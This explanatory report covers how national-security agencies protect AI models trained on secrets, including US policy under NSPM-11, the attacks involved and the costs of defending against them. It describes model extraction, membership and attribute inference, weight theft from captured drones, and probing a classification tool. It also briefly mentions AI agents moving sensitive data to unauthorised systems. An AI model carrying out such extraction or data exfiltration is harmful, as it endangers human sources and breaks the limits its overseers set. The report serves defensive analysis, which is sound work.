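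The attacker will try easier methods first. If the drone stores its weights unencrypted, he can copy them from the storage chip in minutes without analyzing its emissions. Smith and Ingram say more generally that attackers who already have access to a system often find ordinary hacking more practical than mathematical attacks on the model.

Designers add *anti-tamper* protection to military equipment because a crew can't be relied on to destroy everything in time. When a damaged American EP-3 surveillance plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan in 2001, its crew had little training in emergency destruction and left a lot of classified material behind. A drone has no crew, so its protection has to work automatically. One design keeps the weights encrypted and has ground staff load the key before each flight, into memory that loses its contents when the power is cut. Sensors in the case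 erase the key if somebody opens or drills it. Erasing a 32-byte key is almost instant, whereas overwriting gigabytes of weights takes time that a falling drone may not have.

This protection fails if the captor gets the drone with its power on and finds a way past the sensors. He could then tap the memory, as in *TEE.fail*, although many small devices seal the memory in the same package as the processor, which makes it much harder to reach. Sensitive triggers also wipe the key by accident. If a hard landing does this on one flight in a thousand, a fleet making 200 flights a day will lose a working target recogniser every five days on average.

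The agency should probably assume that adversaries will extract the weights from some devices anyway, and choose which models to put on them with that in mind. A recogniser for one type of mission, trained without reports from human sources, exposes less than a general model. But drones of the same type usually carry the same weights, so an adversary who extracts them from one drone can test camouflage against the model used by the whole fleet, until the agency retrains that model and replaces it on every drone.

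Retraining a drone's model doesn't update the protection built into its hardware. A device checks the first software it runs against a *hardware root of trust*, a key or circuit fixed in the chip. If a future quantum computer could forge the signatures it accepts, a captor could make the drone run his own software. The NSA warned in December 2026 that such parts "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A drone bought with a vulnerable chip may therefore need new hardware.

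## What have governments ordered?

The United States has ordered its agencies to keep their AI systems confidential, to test them, and to help AI companies resist distillation. The main order is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June. It doesn't mention membership inference or attribute inference. The memorandum orders agencies to adopt models from several suppliers quickly and to share them widely, which lets more people query them. Older guidance from American and allied cyber agencies describes the attacks in more detail, but most of it is advice.

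### What the memorandum protects

NSPM-11 applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems. It replaced NSM-25, President Joe Biden's memorandum on the same subject.

The memorandum's main security rule requires measures to assure the "appropriate confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability" of AI systems. The memorandum defines reliability but not confidentiality, which in computer security usually means that nobody learns information they aren't authorised to have. On that reading, the rule covers an accomplice who gets Heron to reproduce a report, as well as one who only establishes that the harbour clerk's memo was in the training data or works out which department the source belongs to. The rule almost certainly applies to training data, because the memorandum's definition of AI security includes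 data pipelines and models as well as chips and data centres.

But the agency still has to decide how much confidentiality is "appropriate". It could encrypt Heron's weights, check every login and claim to have complied, even though a logged-in user could still extract a memorised report. The memorandum sets neither a limit on how often an attack may succeed nor a value of ε for differential privacy.

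Distillation is the only one of these attacks that NSPM-11 names. It orders the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The partners may share intelligence about attackers, test models together, vet staff and do joint research. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that the White House had accused China in April of copying American models on an "industrial scale".

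This provision mainly protects what the companies sell. An agency has to rely on the general confidentiality rule to protect what it added by fine-tuning.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from data loss, spillage and adversarial attacks, but none of its public sections uses the term. The classified annex may use it, or the definition may be left over from an earlier draft. The public text contains no instructions for what an agency should do when a Top Secret cable ends up in the weights of a model not approved to hold it. The research section also omits methods of stopping a model from leaking its training data, and gives priority to making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

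Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes it harder for a vendor's employee to plant a backdoor through an update, but it may also delay useful updates, such as a fix for a newly discovered way to extract hidden reasoning, while officials review them. A company that automatically suspends users suspected of copying its model on its public service would probably need the government's permission to do so on a classified network. If the agency refuses, it has to detect copying itself.

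### More models and more people asking

NSPM-11 orders agencies to speed up purchasing so they can get the most advanced models from several vendors. According to *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House fact sheet on the memorandum, eight companies have agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Seven signed on 1 May, and the eighth appears to be Oracle.

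Using several suppliers increases the risk if the agency trains each supplier's model on the same secrets. Suppose a skilled attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting a particular source's name out of any one model. If the chances are independent, he has a

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

chance of getting it from at least one of three models, and a 57 percent chance with eight. These figures are probably too high, because models trained on the same reports will tend to leak the same things. But the attacker can still choose the weakest model.

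If the agency keeps its reports in a document store, adding suppliers costs much less, because none of the models has learned the reports. Having several models also makes it easier to respond to a leak, because an agency that discovers a flaw in one model can switch that model off and let analysts use another.

The order for "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves" is the most likely to increase the number of possible attackers. An enclave is a separately protected part of a network. If four agencies with 5,000 analysts each shared Heron, the number of people who could query it would rise from 5,000 to 20,000. Four sets of servers might hold its weights, and after a spill the agencies would have to find and replace every copy.

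The exchanges must be "consistent with applicable authorities", so existing need-to-know rules still apply. The public text doesn't explain how the agencies should enforce those rules once they have trained a model on restricted reports. The agencies could share a base model and keep each compartment's adapter in its own enclave, but analysts elsewhere would then not benefit from what the adapter had learned.

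Agencies are also finding more uses for AI. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the CIA plans to put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software to help draft judgements and pick out trends. If an assistant made dozens of queries for each task, it would be harder to spot an accomplice by counting queries.

### The argument over speed

The administration argues that slow adoption is dangerous. In NSPM-11, Trump blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that kept the best technology from the armed forces while competitors built their own military AI. The fact sheet says dependence on single vendors left American forces "exposed". CIA Director John Ratcliffe similarly says his agency must not wait for a risk-free approach because "it doesn't exist".

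Adopting new models quickly may also improve security, though the White House doesn't make the argument in these terms. Newer models sometimes resist attacks better. In OpenAI's own tests, for example, attackers recovered hidden reasoning far less often from GPT-6.2 Astra than from GPT-6 Astra. An agency that took a year to approve each new model would go without such improvements.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, supports the memorandum and argues that it requires both speed and safety (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Council on Foreign Relations). He approves of the government doing its own testing and writing its demands into contracts, but he adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. He wants Congress to put the main provisions into law and pay for independent evaluation.

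Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, sees more continuity than change in the new one, but he doubts whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, also sees no dramatic break. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, he said he fully supported speed, but that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

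Others think the new memorandum dropped too much. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says it discarded several layers of review that systems had to pass before deployment. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that it dropped the detailed framework that came with NSM-25, which banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of others and listed minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC, a privacy group, is worried about the rights of people the government watches, not about spies querying models, but a list of minimum practices is also an obvious place to require a test for leaks.

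For inference attacks, Shanahan's warning applies much more to training than to retrieval. An agency that connects a commercial model to a document store too hastily can correct the permissions afterwards, but it can't easily remove secrets from a model's weights. So an agency could adopt new models quickly for retrieval but insist on slow, thorough testing before it trains one on secrets. NSPM-11 allows this, though its public text doesn't require it.

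### Guidance that describes the attacks

The NSA published more specific advice two years before NSPM-11. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), written with American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand partners, is for organisations that run models somebody else built. It recommends storing weights in a separate, tightly restricted enclave. To hinder model inversion, it recommends that a model's interface return only the data a task needs. It also recommends that operators watch for attempts to draw data out of the model or to combine many of its answers, which is close to what an accomplice with an account on Heron would do.

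A second sheet from the NSA and its partners, *AI Data Security* (May 2025), deals mostly with tampered and unreliable data, but it also recommends encryption, access controls and privacy-preserving techniques, including differential privacy. It advises organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input data. This would stop Heron's operators from treating a paraphrase of a Secret report as unclassified, but it doesn't help when the reader has a Secret clearance but no need to know.

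Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year. One section requires the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on threats specific to AI, including model extraction and data leakage. Another calls for security requirements for the companies that supply the department with AI. Data leakage could include membership and attribute inference, but as with NSPM-11, that depends on interpretation.

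The standards institute NIST is writing *control overlays* for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security measures to particular uses, such as a model that an organisation fine-tunes. These overlays don't automatically bind classified systems. The Committee on National Security Systems, a body of officials from across the government, sets the requirements for those systems and has long borrowed from NIST's catalogue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* makes the committee responsible for setting baseline cybersecurity requirements for all of them and holding their owners accountable. An overlay would therefore have much more authority if the committee adopted it.

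Britain's National Cyber Security Centre led the development of the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), which cyber agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines warn that an attacker may reconstruct a model, or the data behind it, by querying it, and they recommend controls on the query interface. The British government published a code of practice on AI cybersecurity in January 2025. Both documents are voluntary and written for developers and operators in general, so neither covers who may query a model trained on data from several compartments.

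### After the deadlines

NSPM-11 gave agencies 90 days for some tasks and 120 for others, so the deadlines fell around 3 September and 3 October 2026. None of the documents it ordered appears to be public.

| What NSPM-11 ordered | Deadline | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Classified annex on sensitive issues | 3 September | Its contents are secret |
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | No public version has appeared |
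| Plan for secure computing centres and an AI test range | 3 September | No public version has appeared |
| Strategy and baseline security practices | 3 October | Officials must review them before publication |
| Standard test methods | 3 October | Officials may publish some and classify others |
| Partnerships against distillation | 3 October | The NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory in September, with no stated link to the order |
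| Data and model exchanges across enclaves | 3 October | Whether any are running is unclear |

The agencies may have met their deadlines despite this silence. They only had to submit the security practices and test methods for review by October, and a governance policy for classified systems might circulate without becoming public. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* noted at the time that outsiders would not see the annex. The annex is the most likely place for rules on inference attacks, since publishing a detailed rule would show attackers what the agencies check for.

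The test methods could matter most for Heron. Requiring testers to report how many training records an attack identifies at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would expose a badly fine-tuned model. The same model might pass if testers had to report only the attack's average accuracy, or only whether the model reproduces its training data when prompted.

Trump ordered agencies on 29 September to say "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law defines as AI, ExecutiveGov reports, and the NSA's AI Security Center is now its Super Intelligence Security Center. In October the centre and its partners issued ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to an NSA press release (2026). The practices deal with AI agents that act outside their users' intentions, for example by moving sensitive data to an unauthorised system. This is a different danger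 from extraction, in which the user gets the answers he intends to get, though an agency might use some of the same preparations after an extraction attack.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September and reduces a risk of leaks. Developers may put non-public information only into AI tools that run on the department's own systems and have its approval. Vendors must guarantee by contract that they won't use government data or prompts to train outside models. Without that guarantee, a secret in a prompt could end up in the weights of a public model, where anyone might try to extract it. Designated officials must also be able to audit how people use the tools.

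The instruction also requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use. An agency that kept similar records for every model it trained could quickly find the ones that a spilled cable had contaminated. But the instruction covers software development, not intelligence analysis.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, as the department's 2021 guidelines encourage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An agency that doesn't monitor a model is unlikely to notice somebody slowly extracting it. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three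 of its ten approved posts by February. Ten projects are too few to judge the whole department, some were at an early stage, and the auditors weren't asking about inference attacks.

More policy may follow in 2027. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report would be due in early February if the count began in October. The Pentagon is also trying to fix the classification labels that every permission check depends on. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes an order of 5 October to test AI tools that help officials classify documents, with a first version due within 180 days. Feinberg, the deputy secretary, complained that current procedures produce incorrect classifications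 and trap "vital data in stovepipes". An Air Force notice in August described high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

More accurate labels would make retrieval safer and let more analysts see documents that officials had classified too highly. But if the pilot succeeds, the tool will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which would make it worth attacking. Someone able to query it could submit invented sentences about a weapon, changing one detail at a time, and learn from the labels which details the Pentagon considers secret.

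## How much do the protections cost the people who use the systems?

Many of the delays and missing features that officials complain about come from purchasing rules, general security approvals and a lack of training. Defences against inference attacks and model extraction, by contrast, mostly restrict what a model can tell an analyst, and some make its answers less accurate. Staff who find their approved tools too limited may turn to public ones, so a strict rule can leave secrets less safe than a looser one would.

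### Twenty minutes or four hours

In September 2026 an anonymous American official told Vincent that they could do as much work in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the unclassified GenAI.mil platform, which had no programming interface, couldn't work inside an email inbox and didn't let the official build agents.

This is one person's estimate for unspecified work, and we can learn little from it about classified networks. The complaint about agents is also hard to reconcile with a Navy photograph from July of GenAI.mil task force members teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. A commentary in DefenseScoop describes the platform's agent builder but says that using GenAI.mil "often requires clunky workarounds". Perhaps the official meant agents that can act in other programs, which are hard to build without an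 interface. Some of the gap may also come from Claude itself, which the Pentagon dropped over contract terms, not to protect secrets.

Other users are happier. A second official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) collected opinions about a week after the platform opened. A senior Army official thought its Gemini model might be the best the military had given him, while a defence official said people were "furious" that it did less than NIPRGPT, an older military chatbot that the Pentagon was retiring. An infantry corporal used it to write his company's operating procedures and found it covered points he had missed. A reservist got usable training plans from it, but they lacked the military's doctrinal terms.

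Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in June that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). These figures don't measure how much time AI saves them, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered everyone to use it. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports that only 18 percent of 3,335 public servants surveyed in ten countries thought their governments used AI effectively. Google, which supplies Gemini to the Pentagon, sponsored the survey.

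Analysts cited by Fortune (2026) say AI saves workers up to an hour a day. The anonymous official claimed to save three hours and 40 minutes on a single piece of work. Both figures could be right if such work comes up only once or twice a week.

### Delays and bills with other causes

For *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office asked 12 agencies what was holding back their use of generative AI. Officials at three of them said they had waited for commercial AI products because of FedRAMP, the government's program for vetting cloud services. FedRAMP covers cloud software of every kind, so this delay would exist even without the threat of membership inference.

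Buying the product can take longer than vetting it. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs say an ordinary contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. By then, the model an agency chose at the start will be badly out of date. GenAI.mil opened with only Gemini, and almost nine months passed before the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* announced two alternatives. It isn't clear how much of that wait was due to security checks.

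Poor training wastes time too. One defence official told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil drew on stored web pages by default, which he considered disastrous for accuracy, and that nobody had taught users to turn this off. An Air Force leader said he wouldn't use the platform until somebody told him exactly which tasks it was for.

The largest price quoted in GAO's 2026 audit was unrelated to secrecy. A company wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license AI for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and the Army refused. Some firms do make money from protecting secrets, by connecting commercial models to restricted files without training on them. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one of these firms, told German that the business is probably worth $2 billion. He is guessing about his own industry, and customers would spend some of that money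 on software to organise files anyway.

The General Services Administration and the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that staff could put only public information into commercial AI tools. The rule is ordinary data protection, but it also keeps secrets out of prompts that a company might later use for training. Pentagon officials told GAO they feared that a model might combine unclassified facts from its training data into a classified answer. They and officials at four other agencies said strict data rules may prevent generative AI research in some areas of their work.

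### What the defences themselves take away

Inference defences add little time. In one test, steering a model away from forbidden subjects made its answers 10 to 25 percent slower. If Heron normally takes ten seconds to answer and an analyst asks 50 questions a day, she would wait at most about two minutes longer each day. Choosing an adapter for her compartment would add less than half a minute.

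The analyst loses more when an answer leaves something out. If the software withholds a report on the customs office, Heron may give her a confident summary without it, and she won't know to ask a colleague. Private training can remove most of what fine-tuning was supposed to add, and the model may then output false information. Researchers measured these losses by testing models, so their figures don't show how often an analyst would reach the wrong conclusion.

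According to German, secure systems often delete questions and answers at the end of a session. This protects an analyst's prompts, but she has to explain her problem again in the next session. The lack of a programming interface is a bigger hindrance to her. It also makes a model harder to copy, though nobody Vincent quotes gives security as the reason GenAI.mil lacked one.

Isolation shifts some of the work of detecting misuse from the company to the agency. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter in April 2026 asking their chief executive to refuse classified military work, partly because Google can't monitor the use of its AI on air-gapped networks, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The employees were worried about how the military would use the models, but Google also couldn't see an insider copying one. The agency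 would need its own staff to watch for that, and some analysts would have to spend time explaining to those staff why they had asked the model questions that turned out to be innocent.

### Harding's dilemma

Emily Harding, the former CIA analyst who warned against feeding a model too much or too little, calls the choice "kind of a Catch-22" in German's article.

Retrieval makes the choice less stark, but some of the most valuable answers come from combining files that no single analyst may read. With ten compartments, there are

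10 × 9 / 2 = 45

pairs in which one compartment's file might explain another's. An analyst admitted to three compartments can see both halves of a connection in only three of those pairs, or about 7 percent. Retrieval that follows her permissions has exactly the same blind spots. A model trained on everything could in principle cover all 45 pairs, and an accomplice could then question it about all ten compartments.

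Long before AI, compartments kept two analysts with separate paper files from comparing them. A model makes this restriction more frustrating because the analysts already have software that could search both files.

### When staff go elsewhere

*Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that about 27 percent of government professionals say they use AI tools their organisation hasn't approved, compared with 34 percent across all industries. Butler argues that bans lead people to hide this use, and that agencies should offer approved tools that meet the same need. The figures come from a survey by her employer, Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools. The 27 percent figure covers government staff in general. People with clearances have more to lose, so fewer of them may use unapproved tools or admit to using them.

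An analyst can't paste a Secret report from an isolated network into a public chatbot, but she can use an unclassified computer to describe her problem in her own words. She might ask which shell companies own the ships that call at a particular port, how customs shifts work there, and how a customs clerk might hide a second income. She has typed nothing classified, but anyone who reads the three questions together can guess that an agency has a source in the customs office. The chatbot's owner may keep the questions in logs that the agency can't protect or delete.

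Suppose blocking a useful feature of Heron prevents two serious leaks a year but drives 100 analysts to public chatbots, where each has a 5 percent chance per year of exposing something equally serious. The agency would then expect to cause five leaks a year while preventing two. These numbers are invented, but an agency can measure part of the trade-off by counting visits to public chatbots from its unclassified network before and after it changes a rule.

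Even a senior cybersecurity official has wanted to use public AI tools. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the cyber-defence agency CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer, setting off several automated security warnings. Hansen, in *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*, reports that the documents weren't classified. CISA said he had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". It said his last use was in mid-July, but Politico dated some of the warnings to early August. Coyer, in *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives*, reports that he had a temporary exception to the agency's block. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) then wrote to ask what he had uploaded, why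 he had needed ChatGPT and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files.

According to CISA, Gottumukkala broke no ban, so the incident is weak evidence that bans push people into secret use. It is better evidence that an agency blocking a tool for most people will face pressure to exempt its leaders, who tend to handle more sensitive documents.

Troops who spoke to DefenseScoop gave better evidence that ordinary staff use outside tools. Some said that colleagues had been using commercial models for award nominations and performance reviews before GenAI.mil opened, and one official worried about spillage. GenAI.mil gave staff a safer place for this work because it accepts controlled unclassified information, which they must protect even though it isn't classified. Its growth suggests that people will use an approved tool if they have one, but it doesn't show that they stopped using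 the others.

### Should agencies accept more risk?

Withholding information can also lead to deaths. The 9/11 Commission found that American agencies had failed to share what they knew, and urged the government to reward sharing as well as secrecy. In NSPM-11, the administration pushes agencies to adopt AI quickly, partly because it thinks delay is dangerous. An agency that counts only leaks will always find a reason to add another restriction, because nobody reports the connections that analysts miss when information is withheld from them.

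Brian Raymond, the former CIA analyst whose company sells retrieval software, gives the opposite warning. If every analyst's AI assistant draws on all the agency's secrets, he told German, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years, exploited a widely shared system. He searched the bureau's case database for his own name and address to check whether investigators suspected him. With a model trained on the same files, he might not have had to guess the right search terms.

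The two sides disagree mainly about quantities that nobody can measure well. Let B be the yearly benefit of opening a system to more people or more uses, L the loss from a serious leak, and q the extra chance of such a leak each year. Opening the system pays if

B > q × L

Suppose opening the system would save 5,000 analysts 15 minutes a day each. That is 1,250 hours a day, or the work of about 156 people. If losing a network of sources would undo 2,000 person-years of work, opening the system is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of that loss by less than about 8 percentage points. If the worst leak would undo 20 person-years of work, opening the system is worthwhile even if the leak is certain. Many officers would reject the first calculation because they would refuse to count a source's life in person-years at all.

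Agencies have the strongest reason to be cautious when training models on secrets, because secrets are so hard to remove from the weights. They can also give users much of what they want without exposing more secrets, by teaching them to use the tools and buying new models faster.

### The controls compared

| Control | Attack it reduces | Attack it leaves open | Cost to the user | Strength of evidence |
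|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, with permissions checked before the search | Extraction of reports from weights; reading outside need-to-know | Copying by authorised readers; leaks through wrong labels | Misses patterns spread over many files | Good, but from unclassified systems |
| Separate adapter for each compartment | Questions about other compartments | Misuse by anyone with a valid key | Little delay; no learning across compartments | Moderate; small models only |
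| Two models that must agree | Extraction of secrets only one model learned | Extraction of secrets both learned | Slightly worse predictions | Moderate; a proof, and tests on recipes and film reviews |
| Training or steering a model to refuse | Casual questions | Repeated attempts; stolen weights | Slower and sometimes less helpful answers | Weak against determined attackers |
| Differential privacy with a small ε | Membership inference and extraction of single records | Inference of repeated facts; copying the model | Rare facts missing or wrong | Strong for the guarantee; moderate for the cost |
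| Rounded or hidden scores | Exact copying of small models; score-based membership tests | Label-only attacks; extraction of memorised text | Harder to judge how sure the model is | Moderate |
| Hidden reasoning | Distillation of reasoning traces | Distillation from final answers | Harder to check an answer | Weak; mostly companies' own tests |
| Query caps and monitoring | Copying a large model | Attacks that need a few dozen questions | Interrupts heavy users and agents; false alarms | Moderate for copying; weak for insiders |
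| Isolation and limits on outgoing data | Outsiders' queries; theft of large weight files | Insiders' questions; theft of small files | Late updates; no connection to outside tools | Good against bulk theft; little public testing on classified networks |
| Encrypted processors and anti-tamper devices | Theft of weights by operators or captors | Questions from any account; some physical attacks | Occasional accidental erasure | Mixed; researchers have broken several products |

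An agency that applied every protection in the table at full strength would have a slow model that retains little information and has few users. It has to choose protections based on what information the system contains and how long that information stays dangerous.

### A logistics assistant

Suppose an army gives 20,000 supply officers an assistant that tells them where fuel and spare parts are and when they will arrive. Stock levels change by the hour, so the assistant has to look them up anyway, and retrieval adds almost no burden for these users. Engineers can fine-tune the model on published manuals, which should teach it the doctrinal terms that the reservist missed without putting any secrets in the weights. Training doesn't need differential privacy because the data contains no secret records.

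The worst danger here is compilation. An officer who can see every base's fuel orders may be able to work out the date of a deployment. The army can show each officer only his own region's data for the next ten days and give wider access to a few planners. If an officer needs a part from another region, the software can order it without showing him the stock there. But because he can't see that stock, he may lose an hour when he could have found a substitute himself.

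The army should probably allow agents and programming access. A squadron may need to check 400 part numbers overnight, and a cap of 200 questions a day would delay half of them until the next night. A high cap makes the model easier to copy, but a thief would mostly get a commercial model with some public manuals in it. The better protection is to give each agent only the permissions of the officer who started it, and to log every search under his name. Unlike most delivery dates, the log keeps its value after the ships have sailed, because a year of orders could show an enemy how this army prepares for war. The army should therefore control the log more tightly than the assistant.

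### A model for reports from human sources

Heron needs much stricter protections if its 50,000 smuggling reports come from human sources. A source may be in danger for decades, and a report can identify him without naming him, for example by describing a meeting that only three people attended. Differential privacy would hide that detail from analysts too, so the agency should not train Heron on these reports and should instead store them in a separate library for each compartment. It should keep the sources' real names in a register that Heron can't search.

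An analyst would still get quick answers from the files she is allowed to read. She would need a second person's approval before letting an AI agent work through a whole library, and she would have to start a new session with fewer permissions before drafting anything for an ally. Those steps might take her half an hour on a busy day, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend protecting a source.

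The missed connections between compartments are a heavier cost. The agency could reduce it by letting a dozen officers, cleared for everything, run searches across all the libraries in an isolated enclave. When they found a payment in one file that explained a ship's new name in another, they would tell the managers of the two compartments, who would decide what their analysts could know. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of working for a foreign service. With 5,000 analysts, the chance that at least one does is

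1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

and with 12 officers it is about 0.1 percent. A single traitor among the 12 would do far more damage than most of the 5,000 could, so the agency would have to watch them more closely than anyone else. The other analysts would also have to wait their turn, and somebody who suspects on Monday that a shipment leaves on Wednesday needs a way to jump the queue.
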